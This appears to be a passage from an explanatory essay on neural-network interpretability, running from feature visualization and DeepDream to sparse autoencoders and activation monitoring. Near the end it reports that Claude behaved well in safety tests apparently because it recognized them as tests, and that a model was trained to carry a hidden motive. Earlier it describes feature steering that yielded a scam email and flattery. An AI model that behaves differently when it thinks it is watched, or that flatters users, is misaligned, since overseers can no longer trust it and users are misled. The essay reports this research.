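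Part of that advantage may come from the task. A photograph of a dog helps people pick out another photograph of a dog, even if the channel responds only to fur. Borowski and colleagues replied that researchers mainly want to explain how networks behave on natural images. That is reasonable, but the task doesn't test Olah and colleagues' argument that optimization separates what causes a channel to respond from what merely appears alongside it.

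Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. Someone who knew that the channel responded to a dog's eye, and not to the whole dog, should have been able to choose the right copy.

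The experiment tested 323 crowdworkers, along with two of the researchers as experts. People were right 60% of the time without example images, and about 67% of the time with either optimized images or photographs. Simple rules that used no examples, such as choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible, were right 63% of the time. The two experts, who had designed the task, did only slightly better than the crowdworkers. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that a square of fixed size is a crude tool, since it may cover more or less than the part that matters. Even so, the experiment was designed to detect the special advantage that the 2017 paper had claimed for optimized images, and it did not find one.

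Researchers later used the two-photograph test to compare networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) applied it to nine models and found that neither larger models nor larger datasets made units easier to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, then found a flaw in the test. They kept the weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. People should have dropped to 50%, the score expected from guessing, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on another network, ViT-B/32.

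Participants could evidently succeed by elimination. If the weakly activating images show corn and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other is the better choice, whatever the unit responds to. This effect is larger for some networks than for others, so accounting for it can reverse their ranking. ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%, but ResNet-50 was only 23 points above its own baseline, while ViT-B/32 was 27 points above its own.

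This makes it hard to accept the 82% and 92% in Borowski and colleagues' study as direct measures of understanding. The finding that photographs work better than optimized images is more reliable, because it held even in the conditions of the second experiment where participants saw no weakly activating images. The problem also affects the test with covered squares less, because that test showed only strongly activating examples and separately measured how people did without any examples.

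Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that people can't solve by elimination. Participants saw an optimized image of a feature, nine photographs that activated it, and heatmaps showing where it was active in each photograph. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, and others described the feature in their own words. They analysed answers from 377 people about six models, using sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons.

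On the clicking task, where 50 represents chance, a conventional classifier scored 86. Four foundation models, which are similar in size but have broader training, scored between 71 and about 80. Participants also agreed less when describing these models' features. Their confidence was a poor guide to their understanding, because they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task. Colin and colleagues found no significant link between how well a model performed and how easily people understood it, although six models are too few to exclude one. Features active in a small area of the picture were easier to understand than those spread across it. Every participant saw the optimized image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so the results do not show how much the optimized image helped.

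### The resemblance to hallucinations

Many people who saw DeepDream's pictures in 2015 compared them to the effects of drugs. Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues at the University of Sussex investigated the comparison in *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology* (2017). They built a system called the Hallucination Machine by filming the campus with a panoramic camera, running DeepDream on every frame, and showing the result in a virtual reality headset.

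Twelve people watched the altered video and the original, and after each video they rated their experience on a questionnaire about altered states. The altered video scored higher on items such as intensity, patterns, strangeness and vividness. Suzuki and colleagues then compared the ratings with those from an earlier study, in which other researchers gave 15 people psilocybin, the active compound in hallucinogenic mushrooms. They found clear evidence of a difference only in overall intensity.

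The comparison with the original video is the stronger of the two, though people who have just watched a video full of patterns would be expected to give "patterns" a high rating. A later study, *Simulated visual hallucinations in virtual reality enhance cognitive flexibility*, repeated the comparison with 52 people and also found higher ratings for DeepDream. The comparison with psilocybin is much weaker because it involved two small groups of different people. On most items the data were too sparse to tell a similar experience from a different one, so the failure to find a difference is not evidence that the experiences were alike.

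In a second experiment, 22 people tried to hold down a mouse button for one, two or four seconds while watching the videos. People who take psychedelic drugs often report that time feels distorted, but the DeepDream video had no measurable effect on timing. Suzuki and colleagues suggested that the distortion may come from the drugs' wider effects on the body and brain.

The mechanisms also differ. DeepDream alters the picture, whereas a drug alters the brain and leaves the scene unchanged. The dogs and patterns that the volunteers saw in the headset really were on the screen, so the volunteers were not hallucinating. Suzuki and colleagues were interested in a looser parallel. In some theories, hallucinations occur because the brain's expectations overwhelm the signals from the eyes, and DeepDream similarly imposes what a network has learned on a picture. The researchers called this parallel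 "functional (though not computational)", but the questionnaires could not test it, because different processes can produce similar images.

DeepDream's images do not resemble all hallucinations either. Suzuki (2026), in *Beyond the reducing valve*, writes that their distortions often look unreal and so fail to capture hallucinations that seem real or arise spontaneously. People with Parkinson's disease, for example, may see a person or animal that they cannot distinguish from a real one.

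## From image neurons to language models

While artists took up DeepDream, Olah kept working on the question behind it, how neural networks work internally. He spent about four years at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group. He then led the interpretability team at OpenAI until December 2020, and left with several colleagues to help start Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. In 2021 he explained that nobody knows how to write a program by hand that recognizes what is in a photograph, or one that translates well, yet training produces networks that do both. He concluded that the networks must contain methods that people have not worked out, and he wanted to find them.

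In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a post on Google's research blog, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) wrote that they had "continued the original line of research behind DeepDream". They noted that the previous year's pictures of neurons showed what a neuron detected but not how it affected the network's answer. Their new tools attached a picture to each neuron and estimated the neuron's effect on the output. A user could see, for example, that the network had detected a floppy ear and that this raised the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle".

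At OpenAI, Olah's team tried to read such connections directly from the weights. They studied circuits, which are small groups of neurons and the weights that join them, and understood a few well enough to write working weights by hand. The largest circuit they had understood in detail by 2021 had about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models already had hundreds of billions. The team also examined CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. One of its neurons responded to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Neurons this easy to explain would be ideal to study, but the team already knew of others that were much harder.

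### A neuron for cats, foxes and cars

*Feature Visualization* includes a GoogLeNet neuron, unit 55 of layer mixed4e, that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. More varied pictures of the fur detector had revealed one property that explained its behaviour, but for unit 55 they only revealed more unrelated things that it responds to.

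A single optimized picture of such a neuron can easily mislead a researcher. If gradient ascent happens to produce a cat, the researcher will label the neuron "cat" and misinterpret its activation whenever a photograph of a car triggers it. Even with the correct label, "cats, foxes and cars", the researcher can't tell from this neuron's activation alone which of them is present. If later layers can distinguish a car from a cat, they must use information from other neurons that are active at the same time.

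Olah and colleagues therefore suggested looking at combinations of neurons. If a layer has n neurons, their activations for one input are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Raising one neuron's activation moves the point along one axis, and raising several together moves it in a direction that combines their axes. These directions can also have meanings. For example, when the researchers optimized a picture for a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron together, they got a black-and-white mosaic.

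Olah and colleagues wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". Random directions often seemed to mean something, though less often than single neurons did. There was also reason to expect more meaningful directions than neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network that needs to represent more things than it has neurons will give them overlapping directions. The overlap does little harm as long as few of those things occur together, since the network then rarely has to separate them.

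### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that searches for these directions. Researchers run the original network, with its weights frozen, on a large amount of data and record one layer's activations each time. Call one such record h. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns h into a longer list of numbers f₁, …, fₘ, one for each feature it can represent:

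fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights, eᵢ·h is the weighted sum of the activations, and bᵢ is a constant that is usually negative, so that weak matches give zero. The second half, the decoder, gives every feature a direction dᵢ of length 1 and tries to rebuild the original activations by adding the directions up:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ + c

where c is another constant. In the standard version, training adjusts all these weights to minimize

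‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the error in the copy. The second penalizes active features, so the autoencoder has to describe each input with a few of them. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions and worse copies. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

The penalty separates overlapping meanings. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one active for cats and cars and the other for foxes and cars. The direction for a cat is (1, 0), for a fox (0, 1), and for a car roughly (0.71, 0.71). Two descriptions fit a photograph with activations (3, 3) perfectly. A cat of strength 3 plus a fox of strength 3 incurs a penalty of 6λ, while a car of strength 4.24 incurs only 4.24λ, so training leads to the car. This answer is wrong if the photograph shows a cat beside a fox, so the method relies on such coincidences being rare.

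Training produces numbered features without labels such as "cat" or "car", so people have to work out afterwards what each one responds to, as they did with neurons. They hope each feature will have only one meaning.

### Strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge

In October 2023 Anthropic's researchers reported that this approach worked on a very small language model, where they found features for DNA sequences, surnames in citations and text in capital letters. A language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict what comes next. In May 2024 Anthropic announced that they had extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the public was then using. Levy wrote about the work for Wired the same month.

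To interpret a feature, the researchers looked at the inputs that activated it. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and on a picture of the bridge. Others responded to bugs in computer code or to conversations about keeping secrets. Erhan and colleagues had passed over this method in 2009 in favour of optimization. Gradient ascent is awkward for text, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make one word slightly more like another.

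The researchers also measured the distance between features by comparing the neurons each one involved. Near the bridge feature they found features for Alcatraz Island, the Golden State Warriors basketball team and *Vertigo*, Hitchcock's film set in San Francisco. The neighbours of a feature for inner conflict included conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22". Nobody had told the autoencoder how these subjects were related, so the sensible groupings are some evidence that the features reflect distinctions the model itself had learned.

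Researchers got more direct evidence by strengthening features. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answered that it was an AI model and had none. With the bridge feature strengthened, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and brought up the bridge in response to almost any question. Claude normally refused to write a scam email, but it drafted one when researchers sufficiently strengthened a feature active on such emails. Strengthening a flattery feature made it praise a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", instead of correcting the mistake as it otherwise would have.

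DeepDream works in the opposite direction. It changes the input x to raise activations, whereas Anthropic's researchers left the input alone, changed the activations, and let the later layers produce an answer. In symbols, with L as the quantity that DeepDream increases and η and α as step sizes:

DeepDream: x ← x + η ∂L/∂x

Strengthening a feature: h ← h + αd

DeepDream stops at the chosen layer, so its pictures can show what activates that layer but not what the network does with the result. Strengthening a feature tests how it affects the output, but does not by itself show which inputs normally activate it.

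Anthropic concluded that the features shape the model's behaviour and do not merely accompany certain words. The experiments support this for the features the researchers changed. However, a feature set to an artificially high strength may be as far from normal operation as an optimized image is from a photograph. The answers about the bridge show how that feature can affect Claude, but they are much weaker evidence of how much Claude relies on it in an ordinary conversation about San Francisco.

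Anthropic also acknowledged that the millions of features were a small subset of what the model had learned, and that finding a full set with the same method would have taken far more computation than training the model. It added that a list of features does not show how the model uses them, so researchers would still need to find the circuits.

### The old method on an image generator

Researchers can also combine sparse autoencoders with DeepDream's way of making pictures, as Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) did with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until a picture remains. It works on a compressed version of the picture, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski applied gradient ascent to that version and then decoded the result.

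They first looked for the stages of noise removal at which a feature was most often active. Then they made a starting picture by strengthening the feature while the generator ran, and took 100 steps of gradient ascent from there. They needed this starting picture because every attempt from random noise ended in noise. They also used small random shifts, as DeepDream does, and, in some runs, the total variation penalty from Mahendran and Vedaldi.

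Raw channels of one layer were compared with the features a sparse autoencoder had found in the same layer. Channel 25 produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, much like a DeepDream picture. Another channel produced butterfly shapes at one stage and noise at the others. The autoencoder's features gave clearer results, including human figures, roses and cables.

Feature 9984 is the best example of why optimization is useful. The pictures optimized for it consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The dataset images that activated it had the same diagonal layout, but their subjects varied so much that a person could easily have missed it. Strengthening the feature in the generator did not produce the diagonal, so the starting picture is unlikely to explain the result.

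The evidence for a general advantage is weak. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the pictures by eye, and they tuned the settings separately for channels and features, so the autoencoder was not the only difference between the two sets. They say they studied the first 30 channels and the first 30 features, but most of the examples they show have much higher numbers, such as 1214 and 10331, and they do not explain how they chose them. Channel 25 is also a doubtful example of a polysemantic unit. All the dataset images that activated it showed animals, so it may respond to animals in general.

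### A defence of single neurons

Nick Cammarata, who worked on circuits with Olah and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, has made a similar objection to much of the original evidence. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the famous examples of polysemantic neurons in GoogLeNet. It attributes the confusing neurons to flaws in the network's design and to weak tools for studying it.

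Cammarata's main test was to train improved versions of the network at sizes differing by up to a factor of 300. If superposition were the cause, smaller networks should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, Cammarata found that their neurons covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one had separate neurons for different kinds. In a network with a better design but the same size and training data as the original, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

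Some neurons still respond to things that look unrelated, and Cammarata thinks most of these developed in small steps during training. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had two arbitrary meanings.

The essay presents its claims as a working hypothesis. It estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses in one language model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, but Cammarata accepts that such figures depend on what counts as one thing. Animals can reasonably count as one thing, while a grouping of cats, foxes and cars is hard to defend under any definition.

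A companion study relied less on how people define a concept. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on the neurons of a newer Qwen model and write a description of each. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom resembles what a neuron detects. More impressively, the agents wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, or pieces of words. In effect, this is activation maximization for text, with an agent's guesses in place of the gradient. Tigges and colleagues still found some polysemantic neurons.

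Goodfire has a commercial interest in showing that networks are easy to read. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Researchers at Anthropic still start from the opposite view. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, treat neurons as polysemantic and describe a further difficulty. Even if researchers found a perfect set of features, a language model would still have to pass them between layers through a list of numbers too short to keep them all separate. Two features that never occur together can therefore appear to have a strong connection, which may do nothing useful or even harm the model's predictions. If this is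 right, better features alone will not let anyone read a network like a computer program.

### From full explanations to practical tests

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they need to understand. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now judge a method by whether it helps with a practical task they can measure.

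Their own work on sparse autoencoders had persuaded them. For much of 2024 they had tried to make the copied activations more accurate for a given number of active features, but nobody could say how accurate a copy had to be, or what a better score would let people do. They learned more from practical tests. They had expected a classifier built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. They also got poor results when they tried to make a model forget chosen information. The features were still good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal, but when researchers already knew what they wanted to study, collecting suitable examples worked better.

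Nanda and colleagues took their main example of useful work from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved 0% of the time, apparently because it often recognized that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. The same operation had strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature, except that the direction was added instead of subtracted. Directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better here than directions found by simpler methods.

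DeepDream came from an engineer's curiosity about hidden layers rather than from a practical goal. Nanda and colleagues accept that important discoveries may often come from research of this kind, and say that their own team disagrees about how much of it to do. They recommend exploring freely for a limited period, often about two weeks, and then checking whether the findings can solve a real task. This seems a reasonable rule for a team working on urgent safety problems, though a project whose use appears only years later would fail the check.

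Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on breaking networks down into understandable components and explaining how they interact. Over the past year it has given more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss a problem. The team therefore wants better "white-box" monitoring, which inspects activations directly. It also uses interpretability to investigate why models have behaved badly, and continues some basic research.

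Researchers can inspect activations by translating them into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system with three copies of a language model. The first copy stays frozen and supplies an activation. The second turns the activation into a written explanation, and the third tries to recover the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the recovered activation is close to the original. Mahendran and Vedaldi had similarly converted activations back into pictures, though they optimized each picture separately.

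Anthropic tried the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. Without the data used to train the motive, an automated investigator with access to the explanations identified it in only 12% to 15% of attempts, but an investigator using other tools did so in less than 3%. The explanations also indicated that Claude recognized it was being tested on 26% of problems in a common programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of a sample of real conversations. This difference makes it less likely that the method simply reports suspicion everywhere.

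The explanations can also be wrong. In one case, the system reported that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) states that the training rewards explanations for helping to recover the activation, but does not explicitly reward them for being faithful. A false explanation can be fluent, which makes it harder to spot than Mahendran and Vedaldi's static, which also matched a photograph's activations but looked wrong. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods. The system also writes hundreds of tokens per activation, so running it on every word of a long conversation would take too much computation.
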